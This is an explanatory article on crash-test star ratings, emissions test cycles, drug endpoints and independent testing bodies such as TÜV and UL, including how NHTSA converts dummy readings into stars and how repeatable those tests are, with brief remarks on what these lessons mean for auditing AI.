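# Safety ratings and independent testing bodies in regulated industries, and their lessons for measuring AI safety

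## What safety ratings, endpoints and testing bodies are, and how they arose

Safety ratings, clinical endpoints and independent testing bodies help people judge a product's likely harm before many people have used it. A safety rating is a published grade that ranks products by their results on a standard test, usually above the legal minimum. An endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge a treatment in a clinical trial, and they set it before the trial begins. An independent testing body is an organisation, separate from the maker, that tests products or checks the maker's own tests.

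Safety ratings, endpoints and testing bodies all rely on substitutes for what happens in real use. A crash into a barrier stands for the crashes of ordinary traffic, and a few thousand trial patients stand for everyone who will later take the drug. People working in car safety, exhaust control and medicine have spent decades finding out how good their substitutes are. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, and several groups propose borrowing the older industries' tests and institutions.

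### Minimum standard, approval, rating and audit

People use "passed its safety tests" for four quite different judgements, and a single new car can be subject to all of them.

A legal minimum standard is a rule about performance. In the United States, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes such rules for vehicles, including their brakes, seat belts and fuel tanks. NHTSA (2020) describes them as a threshold that a vehicle must meet. By law, each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, so that a maker can tell whether its car passes. A car that barely passes has the same legal standing as one that passes easily.

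An approval is an authority's decision to let a particular product go on sale. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) governs the approval of new vehicles. An authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the technical and administrative requirements, and the maker then issues a certificate for each vehicle it builds, declaring that it conforms to the approved type. Medicines also need approval, but drug regulators weigh benefits against harms, which is less clear-cut than checking a vehicle against a list of requirements.

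The European Commission's *Safety Ratings* (2018) explains that legislation sets minimum standards after long discussion, while the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which crash-tests new cars and awards them stars, tries to get makers well above those standards quickly. Two stars were the industry norm when the programme began in the late 1990s. By 2018, most new cars on sale in the EU had five. Euro NCAP therefore has to keep raising its requirements, and a five-star car from one year is not equal to a five-star car from ten years later. Euro NCAP does not approve cars for sale, and a car with no stars can be legal to sell.

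*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper distinguishes two activities within an audit. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the company that runs it. At a car factory, verification might mean checking that the brake-test records are genuine, and evaluation might mean finding out how the company treats an engineer who reports a fault.

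They favor auditing whole AI companies because harm can come from a system that a company uses only internally, or from the theft of a system, and no test of the released product would catch either. They concede that if a company claims very little, an auditor can verify every claim and learn almost nothing, so they also want audits to measure companies against outside standards.

### Who does the testing

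Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. BSI, the British standards body, notes that a first, second or third party can do it. The first party is the maker. The second is the customer, such as a hotel chain that tests a few kettles before ordering ten thousand. A third party neither makes nor buys the product. Its value lies in having no stake in the result, which is hard to arrange when somebody has to pay for the test.

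Europe and the United States use these parties differently in regulating cars. Europe has type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of car before it is sold. The United States has self-certification. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025), the manufacturer, not the agency, certifies that a car complies, and the law requires the manufacturer to exercise "reasonable care" in doing so.

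NHTSA checks vehicles for compliance after they go on sale. According to *OVSC Mission*, a description of the agency's compliance office, NHTSA has picked a sample of vehicles and equipment to test each year since 1968. It buys the cars from ordinary dealers, so that it gets what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a car appears to fail, the maker may examine it, review the data and question the laboratory's staff. The agency can then press for a recall and, if there is none, take legal action. It publishes its test procedures in advance but warns that they can be less strict than the standard itself, so passing them does not guarantee compliance.

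The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, calls type approval "verify-but-trust" and the American system trust-but-verify. The labels favour the system its members know best, but they describe the order of events correctly. Self-certification lets a bad design reach customers before any outsider has tested it. Type approval catches the design earlier, but the car the authority examines may differ from the cars that later leave the factory. VDA, the German car industry's association, acknowledges that European approval used to consist mainly of testing prototypes. The 2018 regulation also obliges member states to spot-check approved cars, which brings Europe somewhat closer to American practice.

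Independent testing requires trust in the laboratory rather than the maker, and accreditation is the usual way to establish that trust. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, follows the international standard in defining accreditation as a formal demonstration, by a third party, of a testing body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation in specific activities. A laboratory accredited to test kettles is therefore not accredited to test child seats. ISO (2020), the second edition of the standard, was the first to define "impartiality" and "independence", more than a century after the first independent laboratories opened.

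### Words for a good measurement

Suppose someone with a bad back buys a new mattress and decides, before sleeping on it, to judge it by the number of nights in the next month that pain wakes her. That number is her endpoint. Choosing it beforehand matters because, if she waited for the results, she could pick something that happened to improve, such as her mood or the time it takes her to fall asleep, and credit the mattress.

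A surrogate is a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. For example, blood pressure is used as a surrogate for stroke because it responds to treatment within weeks, while a stroke may not occur for twenty years, if at all. Surrogates give faster results but carry some risk of error, since a treatment can improve the measurement without improving the outcome.

Road safety has measures similar to surrogates, which the European Commission calls intermediate outcomes. These are quantities with a causal link to death and serious injury. Sweden, for example, tracked the share of new cars sold that had the highest Euro NCAP score. The share rose from 20% at the start to 57% in 2014, against a target of 80% for 2020. A government can check such a figure every year without waiting for deaths to accumulate. But these measures are always at risk from Goodhart's law, which Brundage and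 colleagues describe as the tendency to optimise for a metric, once it becomes a target, at the expense of the outcome it was meant to measure.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A mathematics exam written in long, tangled sentences has poor construct validity because it partly measures reading. Predictive validity is the degree to which results forecast what happens outside the test. A driving test has predictive validity if people who pass with few faults later crash less often than people who barely pass. A measure can have one kind of validity without the other. A driver's age predicts crashes fairly well, which is why insurers ask for it, but it does not measure driving skill.

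Repeatability is agreement between repeated tests in one laboratory, and reproducibility is agreement between laboratories. Weighing yourself twice in a minute on the same bathroom scales checks repeatability, and comparing the result with the scales at the doctor's checks reproducibility. Neither guarantees a correct reading, since scales that always show three kilos too many are still repeatable. For audits, which rely on a person's judgement, the corresponding idea is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

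### Boilers and wiring

The oldest of these institutions arose from the use of steam boilers. On 28 January 1865 a boiler exploded in a brewery in Mannheim, in the Grand Duchy of Baden, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history of the episode, traces the accident to a crack that an inspection could have found. Baden had no inspections at the time. Neighbouring Prussia had had official ones since 1856, but TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine* says that most of the inspectors, who were at first policemen and later surveyors and master builders, lacked the knowledge for the job.

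A better model came from England, where entrepreneurs in Manchester founded an association in 1855 to inspect its members' boilers. TÜV Nord puts the association's accident level at a tenth of that under Prussia's state inspectors. The comparison may overstate the benefit of private inspection, because TÜV Nord is itself descended from the private associations, and owners who volunteered for inspection probably looked after their boilers better to begin with.

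On 6 January 1866, 22 Baden entrepreneurs founded a similar association in Mannheim. It was the first of the bodies that took the name TÜV (Technischer Überwachungsverein, or technical inspection association) in the later 1930s. The Meile der Innovationen account gives the state a larger role in the association's growth than Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*, which describes voluntary inspection so successful that the state withdrew. Few owners joined at first. Membership grew only in 1868, after Baden's trade ministry called on every boiler operator to sign up. Only then could the association hire its first engineer, Carl Isambert, who found safety valves wedged shut on his early rounds. Binding principles for testing materials came only in 1881. In 1900 imperial law gave the associations authority over the boilers of non-members too. Besides improving safety, having their own association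 let the owners keep state officials out of their factories.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, present the TÜV's history as a guide for AI and urge the creation of trusted third parties before the first disaster. They may well be right about acting early, but Mannheim is an odd precedent for it, because the explosion came first and private initiative stalled until a ministry pressured the owners.

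In the United States, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark still appears on electrical goods, grew out of fire insurers' concern about the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where miles of electrical wiring ran through buildings of jute and plaster. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016) recounts that in 1892 the insurers considered refusing cover. Instead they sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who had already tried and failed to persuade his employers in Boston to adopt a system for testing equipment before it reached the public. His inspections helped persuade the insurers to write the policies. Afterwards, he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station on his own initiative, with backing from insurers and some equipment makers but no statute. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* dates its first test to 24 March 1894 and values its equipment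 at $350.

### Medicines, cars and smog

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, and its chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. As Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance before shipping it, but not its toxicity, which US law did not require it to test. The laboratory of the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, was the first to identify the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work recovering the bottles. The only charge it could bring was misbranding, because the product was called an "elixir", which implied alcohol, and contained none. If the label had said "solution", the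 FDA would have had no legal power to seize the product.

*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* reports that 105 patients died, and the FDA's chronology gives 107 deaths, many of them children. A reform bill had been pending in Congress for five years. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, and from then on a manufacturer had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

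The pattern repeated with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in children whose mothers took it in early pregnancy. Ballentine credits the 1938 law with sparing the United States a disaster on the scale of Germany's and England's. The scandal abroad nevertheless pushed another pending bill through Congress, the Drug Amendments of 1962, which required makers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. To show that a drug works, somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit, so endpoints became central to drug law.

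Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* had persuaded many readers that car design was partly to blame. NHTSA's handbook dates the first federal standards to 3 February 1967. The Clean Air Act of 1970 followed years of smog, especially in Los Angeles, where chemists had traced the haze to sunlight acting on fumes from exhausts and refineries. California regulated exhausts before the federal government did.

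Consumer groups in Europe published crash ratings before Euro NCAP existed. According to the European Commission, a German motoring organisation and magazines were publishing frontal crash results in the late 1980s, and the British magazine *Which?* published ratings based on inspections and component tests in the early 1990s.

Private bodies acted before the state where someone with money or influence bore the loss. A boiler owner could lose his factory, an insurer paid for the fire, and a motorist could choose another car. Smog was different because each driver breathes mostly other people's exhaust, so a buyer gains almost nothing by choosing a cleaner car. That probably explains why no insurer or motoring club set up its own emissions regime before the state did.

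### What each kind of evidence can answer

Laboratory tests can show how a product behaves under set conditions before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission regards crash-test ratings as more objective than ratings from accident records, but only for the conditions tested. Accident records cover every kind of crash and every seat in the car, but they arrive late, and analysts must adjust for who drives each car and where.

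Field data of that sort show what happens in use but are much weaker evidence of why. TÜV Rheinland, another heir of the boiler associations, reports 18 explosions among Germany's 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from 0.3 to 0.1 per thousand boilers. Inspection may explain much of the fall, but rules for materials, guidelines for boiler design and training for stokers also arrived in those two decades, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

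A randomised trial can settle that kind of question. Researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that the groups differ systematically only in the treatment. If outcomes then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is the treatment's effect. Researchers cannot assign car crashes this way, but they can randomise some of the arrangements under which inspectors work.

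Much of the evidence on failures of testing bodies comes from case histories. DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained* appeared in 2019, days after a dam holding mining waste collapsed in Brazil and killed hundreds of people. TÜV Süd, the successor of the Mannheim association, had recently inspected the dam. A case like this can reveal who paid the inspector, what the inspector knew and which warnings led to no action, but not how often inspectors fail, because dams that hold are not investigated.

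## How crash tests are turned into star ratings

In 1978 NHTSA began crash-testing new cars, starting with the 1979 model year, so that buyers could compare their safety. It called the scheme the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), a name that Europe, Australia and Japan later adopted. Its frontal test is the oldest and the easiest to follow. Sensors in a dummy record the crash, formulas convert the recordings into a probability of injury, and a short table converts that probability into stars. People chose the speed, the dummy, the formulas and the cut-offs, and changing any of these choices would have changed some cars' ratings.

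### Speed, barrier and dummy

Technicians run the car into a rigid barrier so that the whole width of its front hits at once, with one dummy in the driver's seat and another beside it. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, compares this test with the one then used to check cars against the legal standard. The legal test ran at 30 mph and the rating test at 35, which gave the rating crash 36% more energy because energy rises with the square of speed. The rating test also used every seat belt in the car, while the legal test relied on protection that works without the occupant's help, such as air bags.

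Nearly every car passed the legal test easily, with scores bunched far below the limits, so the test was no use for ranking them. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a later review, the rating test is run at a higher speed than the legal one to make the differences between vehicles easier to see.

A small car with five stars may be less safe than a large one with four, because the cars are tested against a rigid barrier. In a barrier crash each car absorbs only its own energy, so a heavy car gains nothing from its weight. When two cars collide, the heavy one pushes the light one backwards, and the people in the light one fare worse. NHTSA therefore told buyers to compare only vehicles within 500 pounds of each other.

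The dummy represented an average man, 5 feet 9 inches tall and about 165 pounds, with sensors in its head, chest and thighs. Until the mid-1990s the carmaker could choose between two models, the Hybrid II and the newer Hybrid III, which has a more flexible neck and a more human posture. In rating tests of cars without air bags, GAO found that head scores averaged 903 with the older dummy and 1,141 with the newer one (lower is better). In cars with air bags, the older dummy averaged 695 and the newer one 511. The averages come from different cars, and makers rarely used the Hybrid III in cars without air bags (only six cases), so the dummy may not account for the whole gap. GAO thought it reasonable to assume that makers picked whichever dummy they expected to produce the better score. NHTSA ended the choice in its rating tests with the 1996 model year and in the legal tests from September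 1997.

### The Head Injury Criterion

The head score is called the Head Injury Criterion, or HIC. It condenses a recording of the head's acceleration into one number:

$$HIC = \max_{t_1,\,t_2} \left\{ (t_2 - t_1) \left( \frac{1}{t_2 - t_1} \int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt \right)^{2.5} \right\}$$

Here a(t) is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity (g), with all three directions combined, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end, in seconds, of a stretch of the recording. The formula raises the average acceleration over that stretch to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the result by the stretch's duration. A computer tries every possible stretch of up to 36 milliseconds and keeps the highest result.

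A steady 60 g for 36 milliseconds gives a HIC of 1,004, just above the legal limit of 1,000. Halving the duration halves the score, but halving the acceleration divides it by nearly six. A short, hard blow, such as a head striking a steering wheel, therefore scores much higher than a long, gentle one, such as a head sinking into an air bag.

NHTSA adopted the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) on the strength of research into skull fractures, and carmakers cited this research when they objected to some of the results. A dummy's head can whip forward and produce a high HIC without touching anything. The carmakers argued that such a score was meaningless because a skull does not fracture unless something hits it. They accepted that the brain can be injured without contact but said that the sensors did not measure that risk. They stood to gain from challenging HIC's construct validity, but they had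 a point, because HIC ignores how fast the head rotates, which matters for brain injury.

The chest measurement is the highest acceleration of the upper chest. The legal limit was 60 g over 3 milliseconds, a level that researchers had linked to four or more broken ribs. Sensors also recorded the force along each thigh bone, which had a limit of 2,250 pounds, but this reading was not used to calculate star ratings in the 1990s.

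### Injury risk curves

An injury risk curve converts a measurement that few car buyers could interpret, such as a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) of 600, into a probability of injury. To draw the curve, researchers strike human cadavers with known force and record whether each one suffers the injury. Some people's bones break under loads that others withstand, so no single threshold separates safe from unsafe. The researchers therefore fit an S-shaped curve to the results, which stays low for weak blows, climbs through the range where some specimens break and others don't, and flattens out near 100%.

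NHTSA's head curve goes back to one that Priya Prasad and Harold Mertz, two specialists in crash injury, published in 1985. In the 1990s the agency used these two equations, where "exp" is the exponential function and C is chest acceleration in g:

$$P_{head} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(5.02 - 0.00351 \times HIC)}$$

$$P_{chest} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(5.55 - 0.0693 \times C)}$$

The two constants in each equation set the position and steepness of the curve. Dividing the first by the second gives the point at which half of people would suffer a serious injury, which is a HIC of 1,430 for the head and an acceleration of 80 g for the chest. At the legal HIC limit of 1,000, the head equation gives an 18% chance of serious injury, close to the one-in-six chance that NHTSA had always attached to that limit.

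The curves are less trustworthy at the low end. A HIC of zero, which means the head did not accelerate at all, still gives a 0.7% chance of serious head injury. That hardly matters when the best grade allows a 10% chance, but it would matter a lot if someone used the same curves to estimate injuries in gentle crashes, where most readings are low.

### From risk to stars

For its first fifteen years, the programme published the raw readings. Critics said the readings confused buyers, and a Senate committee pressed NHTSA to find a clearer format. The agency asked consumers what they could use and introduced stars in December 1993. *The New Car Assessment Program* (Hackney and Kahane, 1995) describes the stars as a simplified, non-numeric format that applied from the 1994 model year.

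To get from two risks to one grade, NHTSA combined them into the chance of a serious injury to the head, the chest or both:

$$P_{combined} = P_{head} + P_{chest} - P_{head} \times P_{chest}$$

Subtracting the product avoids double-counting people who would suffer both injuries. Suppose a car scores a HIC of 600 and a chest acceleration of 45 g. The head equation gives a risk of 5.1% and the chest equation 8.1%. Their sum is 13.2% and their product is 0.4%, so the combined risk is 12.8%, which earns four stars.

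The cut-offs below are NHTSA's, as GAO lists them. The right-hand column gives the HIC, calculated from those cut-offs, that would put a car in each band if its chest acceleration were 45 g.

| Stars | Combined risk of serious injury | HIC, with chest at 45 g |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | up to 10% | up to about 334 |
| 4 | 10–20% | 334–888 |
| 3 | 20–35% | 888–1,179 |
| 2 | 35–45% | 1,179–1,317 |
| 1 | above 45% | above 1,317 |

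A car that barely met both legal limits in the 35 mph crash, with a HIC of 1,000 and 60 g, would have a combined risk of 34% and get three stars. So three stars in this system meant roughly the protection the law required, but in a more violent crash.

The combining formula is exact only if head and chest injuries are independent, meaning that a person with broken ribs is no more or less likely to have a head injury. That is unlikely, since a frail person is more prone to both. If the injuries overlapped as much as possible, so that everyone with the less common injury also had the other, the combined risk for the car in the example would be 8.1% instead of 12.8%, and it would have five stars. The true risk is somewhere between the two. Assuming independence has little effect on comparisons between cars as long as NHTSA treats them all alike, but it makes the percentage behind a star rating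 less exact than it looks.

NHTSA changed the calculation for the 2011 model year. It put a small female dummy in the front passenger seat. The head score now uses a window of at most 15 milliseconds, so it focuses on hard contact. Chest compression replaced chest acceleration, and neck and thigh injuries now count too. To combine the four risks, the agency multiplies the chances of escaping each injury and subtracts the result from one, which extends the old formula to more parts of the body. It then divides the combined risk by a fixed baseline of 15%, so the stars compare a car's risk with that of a typical car when the system began. The agency also added an overall rating that combines the frontal, side and rollover results.

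### The Citation crashes

NHTSA normally crashes one car of each model. By 1995, GAO could find only one occasion when the agency had crashed the same model repeatedly to see whether the results agreed. Machey and Gauthier (1984), in *Results, Analysis and Conclusions of NHTSA's 35 MPH Frontal Crash Test Repeatability*, report 14 crashes of 1982 Chevrolet Citations, built consecutively on the same production line to make them as alike as possible. Three laboratories, in New York State, Arizona and Ohio, each crashed at least four.

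The head scores varied widely. GAO, which counts 12 crashes rather than 14, reports driver scores from 495 to 954, with a mean of 685. *Repeatability of Frontal Offset Crash Tests* (Meyerson, Zuby and Lund) also counts 12 but gives the lowest score as 522. The scores varied partly because the Citation had no air bag and its steering column moved by different amounts in different crashes, so the driver's head hit different parts of the wheel's rim and twice missed the wheel altogether. On the passenger side, the floor sometimes buckled and pushed the dummy's knee up into its face.

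One laboratory consistently recorded the highest head and chest readings and another the lowest, and none of the small differences in procedure explained the pattern. The test therefore had problems with reproducibility across laboratories as well as repeatability, and the analysis could not show how much of the variation came from the car, the dummy, the instruments or the laboratory.

GAO calculated from the spread that two head scores less than 219 points apart are not significantly different. Even that margin seems too small, because it suits a comparison between one crash and a fixed number, such as the limit of 1,000. When NHTSA has crashed two models once each, both scores contain error, so the gap would have to be about 1.4 times as large, or about 310 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

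Whether a second crash would change a car's star rating depends on where the car sits in its band. The car in the example, with a HIC of 600, is more than 260 points from either edge of the four-star band and would probably keep its rating. A car with a HIC of 800 and the same chest reading also gets four stars, but a repeat crash 219 points higher would raise its combined risk from 17% to 26% and leave it with three. A car model whose true average lies exactly on a boundary gets the better rating about half the time, depending on which individual car NHTSA happened to buy. The two-star band is only 138 points wide, which is narrower than the error in a single test.

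GAO's second source covered newer cars. Makers had voluntarily sent NHTSA the results of their own crash tests, run to the same procedure, for models from 1991 to 1994. GAO converted both sets of results into stars for 119 pairs of tests. The driver's rating agreed in 55% of pairs and the passenger's in 45%, and about 8% differed by two stars or more. The makers' tests leaned slightly towards higher ratings, with more stars in 70 of the 120 disagreements in GAO's tables and fewer in 50. That lean is surprisingly small given that makers could choose which results to send, and most of the disagreement looks like noise rather than favouritism.

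GAO recommended that NHTSA repeat the Citation study and tell the public how reliable the scores were. The Department of Transportation agreed to update its information on reliability, though GAO worried that the department thought the stars had already solved the problem. Stars can sometimes make the problem worse, because two cars with a trivial difference in risk can receive ratings a whole star apart.

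### Offset, side and rollover tests

A full-width crash stops the car violently, so it tests belts and air bags severely. It tests the car's structure less severely, because the whole front shares the load. Many real crashes involve only one side of the front. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by US motor insurers, began rating cars on an offset test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a crushable barrier at 40 mph. Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997, using much the same offset test, a side impact test, and tests of how badly the front of the car would injure pedestrians.

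The offset test came out of European research, and its designers chose a crushable barrier partly to make the test repeatable. The barrier's edge is weak, so hitting it a few centimetres to one side matters less. IIHS grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based on the dummy's readings, its movement and how far the crash pushes the structure into the cabin. Meyerson and colleagues at IIHS looked at seven models that the institute had crashed twice. Among the models with enough data to compare, only the Ford Taurus's overall grade would have changed, from good to acceptable.

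That is much better than the Citation result, though the two aren't strictly comparable. All seven models had air bags, which removed the random variation caused by where the head hit the steering wheel. The institute was also judging its own test, using pairs of crashes it had not planned as a study of repeatability. And grades that combine many measurements into four broad categories are bound to vary less than the measurements do. In the two crashes of an Infiniti Q45, for example, a main structural rail buckled in only one, yet the overall grade was the same.

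NHTSA later added ratings for two other common types of fatal crash, side impacts in the 1997 model year and rollovers in 2001. GAO reports that frontal crashes accounted for about 41% of occupant deaths in the United States in 2003, rollovers for 30% and side impacts for 22%. At first, NHTSA calculated the rollover rating without a crash test, dividing half the distance between the left and right wheels by the height of the car's centre of gravity, so low, wide cars scored well. In 2004 it added a driving test, the "fishhook", in which a machine steers sharply one way and then the other while sensors check whether the wheels lift.

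IIHS introduced a side test in 2003 with a barrier shaped like the front of a sport utility vehicle, because such vehicles were becoming common and strike a car's door higher up. In 2012 it added a small-overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier. Many designs did badly at first, since the force passes outside the main rails that makers had strengthened for the earlier tests. Results like these are a good argument for varying the tests, because makers had designed protection for the laboratory crashes and some of it did not extend far enough to help in a slightly different one.

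### Crash avoidance

The newer additions give cars credit for features that help prevent crashes. According to Reuters' *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026), NHTSA added electronic stability control, forward collision warning and lane departure warning to the US programme in 2011, and rear visibility systems in 2013. In 2015 it decided to add automatic emergency braking, beginning with the 2018 model year.

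In these tests, a technician drives the car towards a target on a track and the system either meets the criteria or does not, with no injury risk curve involved. According to the law firm Sidley's note *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, a car that meets the latest criteria gets a check mark on NHTSA's website, separate from its stars. Keeping the two separate is sensible because stars represent the probability of injury once a particular crash has happened. Including a braking test in the stars would first require an estimate of how many crashes the brakes would prevent.

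### Crowding at the top

As carmakers designed for the test, scores improved and the differences between cars narrowed. GAO calculates that the average combined risk in the US frontal test fell from 51% for 1980 models to 19% for 1993 models. Head scores ranged from 521 to 4,513 in 1979 and from 273 to 1,459 in 1993. People in the industry told GAO that the rating test had become the real regulation, even though no car had to pass it. Determining whether the roads became safer to the same degree requires accident data.

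By 2005 most vehicles had four or five stars, and GAO warned that the ratings gave makers little reason to improve and did little to help buyers compare vehicles. NHTSA was also raising the speed of the legally required frontal test to 35 mph, the same as the rating test, which had been more demanding because it was faster.

Crowding also makes the measurement problem worse. If the real differences between cars shrink while the error in a single crash stays the same, error accounts for more of the differences buyers see. The head scores of 1979 cars differed by thousands of points, so the test could easily pick out the worst. It is much less likely to rank cars correctly when they are all fairly good.

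A rating body can respond by raising its thresholds or adding tests, and IIHS does both. According to its *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car needs good ratings in the moderate-overlap, small-overlap, side and pedestrian crash prevention tests to win the institute's top award this year. It also needs at least acceptable ratings for its headlights and in a tougher test, introduced in 2024, of whether it brakes for other vehicles. The institute tightened its criteria for 2026, but WTKR's *IIHS announces 2026 top safety awards with stricter crash requirements* reports that 63 models had won one of its two awards by the time of the announcement, up from 48 at the same point a year earlier. Carmakers know the criteria in advance and design for them, so stricter criteria reduce the number of top-rated cars only for a while.

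Euro NCAP now updates its protocols every three years, with the next set due in 2029. The fixed schedule lets carmakers plan, since a new car takes several years to develop, and it keeps the top grade from being outdated for long. But a buyer comparing a 2025 car with a 2026 one has to look up which rules applied to each, and a researcher cannot treat a rising share of five-star cars as a consistent measure of progress.

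### The programmes in 2026

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols award points for four stages of an accident: safe driving, crash avoidance, protection in the crash and rescue afterwards. According to the motor-trade publication WardsAuto, cars now score better for having physical buttons, monitoring the driver's attention, and offering driver assistance that works in poor light and bad weather. Electric door handles must also let rescuers in after a crash.

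The frontal test has also changed from a fixed wall to a moving barrier. The car and barrier now run at each other at a combined 100 km/h and collide across half their width. The barrier weighs 1,500 kg, up from 1,400 kg, because European cars have grown heavier. The car and the dummies, which are from a newer family called Thor, together produce 300 channels of data. A new female dummy has a list price above €1.3 million.

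In the United States, the stars still come from the frontal, side and rollover tests, and the changes of the past two years are separate from them. In late 2024, NHTSA approved a pedestrian protection test and four driver-assistance tests: pedestrian automatic emergency braking, lane keeping assistance, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention. The new tests were due to start with the 2026 model year, but NHTSA (2025) postponed them to 2027. Tesla's 2026 Model Y became the first car to pass the driver-assistance tests, ahead of the deadline. At the time, the agency was separately investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system copes with poor visibility.

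The first pedestrian results followed in September 2026, when NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced that 102 models from 10 makers had met the criteria. *Automakers Are Facing A New Kind Of Federal Safety Test* (Abraham, 2026) describes how technicians fire dummy heads at the bonnet and windscreen, an upper leg at the bonnet's edge and a whole lower limb at the bumper. The website shows each model as passed, failed, pending or not submitted. Readers can't judge how hard the test is from the total of 102, because a maker with a poor design may not have submitted it.

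NHTSA (2026) has also proposed adding automatic braking for cars reversing towards a pedestrian. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) summarises a broader proposal from August, open for public comment until 16 October. It would delay a crash avoidance rating by a year, and the updated crashworthiness and overall ratings by two. It would also drop the fishhook test and rely on a steering manoeuvre from the legal standard for stability control. The rollover rating that NHTSA calculates from a car's shape would stay. Driver monitoring for drowsiness would arrive with the 2036 model year, a decade later than in Euro NCAP's ratings.

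Michiel van Ratingen, secretary general of the rival programme Euro NCAP, told WardsAuto that NHTSA is slow because it is a government regulator whose decisions have to pass through Congress. The latest delay only partly supports his explanation. Congress had required the new driver-assistance tests, according to Reuters, and the administration postponed them after carmakers asked for more time. According to Sidley, the pedestrian test was also delayed because NHTSA had not yet published its procedure.

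## How emissions limits and laboratory driving cycles are set

An exhaust test measures how many grams of each pollutant a car emits per kilometre or mile, and an authority compares the result with a legal limit. Regulators consider harm to health only when they choose the limit, so testers don't have to estimate it for each car, as crash raters do when they use an injury risk curve to interpret a dummy's readings. The limit is of little use unless the test drive is also specified, because a car that meets 60 milligrams per kilometre in gentle driving may exceed it when the driver accelerates hard.

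In the US, carmakers certify their own compliance with crash safety rules, but for exhaust emissions they need a certificate from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a car. The carmaker usually runs the emissions tests itself.

### A car on rollers

Technicians first leave the car at room temperature, usually overnight, so that it starts cold. This matters because the catalytic converter, which turns exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases, hardly works until it is hot. Technicians then push the car onto a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that resists the wheels as the road and the air would. A driver follows a driving cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds shown on a screen, and has to keep the car's speed within a narrow band around it.

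The exhaust flows into a tunnel, where filtered air dilutes it. Dilution keeps water vapour from condensing and carrying some of the pollutants away. The equipment holds the total flow of exhaust and air constant, so when the engine emits more exhaust, less air enters and the mixture becomes more concentrated. A small, steady sample of the mixture fills a bag. The concentration in the bag at the end is the average for the whole drive, and the mass of a gas follows from

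$$m = V \times \rho \times c$$

where V is the volume of the mixture, ρ the density of the pollutant and c its concentration, less whatever the dilution air already contained. Take an illustrative drive of 23.25 km that produces 300 cubic metres of mixture with 1.5 parts per million of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. At 2,050 grams per cubic metre, the mass is 0.92 grams and the result is 40 mg/km. An error of half a part per million would shift that by 13 mg/km, so laboratories need clean air and careful calibration. For soot, technicians weigh a filter before and after the drive.

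The US city test, FTP-75, uses three bags. According to DieselNet, a reference site on engine emissions, the car runs a cold 505-second phase and then a longer phase with the engine warm. After a ten-minute stop, it repeats the first phase hot. If m is the mass in each bag and d the distance of each phase, the result is

$$E = 0.43\,\frac{m_1+m_2}{d_1+d_2} + 0.57\,\frac{m_3+m_2}{d_3+d_2}$$

The first fraction represents a trip that starts with a cold engine, the second represents one that starts with a hot engine, and the weights reflect how common each kind of trip is. TransportPolicy.net's *US: Light-duty: FTP-75* explains that the second bag is used for both trips, so the laboratory runs that phase only once.

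If the bags hold 300, 20 and 40 milligrams of pollutant and each trip is 7.5 miles, the result is 23 mg/mile, and three-quarters of it comes from the first 505 seconds. An engineer who wants a better score will therefore work on heating the catalyst faster. This also reduces emissions on the road, but mainly on short trips.

### Three driving cycles

Federal engineers made the US cycle by recording a drive. Around 1970, six drivers took a 1969 Chevrolet over a Los Angeles route that resembled a commute. The engineers discarded one recording as erratic. Of the other five, they chose the one closest to the average duration and cut it to 7.5 miles, the length of a typical trip in the city. They reduced any acceleration above 3.3 mph per second, because the dynamometers of the time could not reproduce it. The US legal code still calls the cycle LA-4, after the route.

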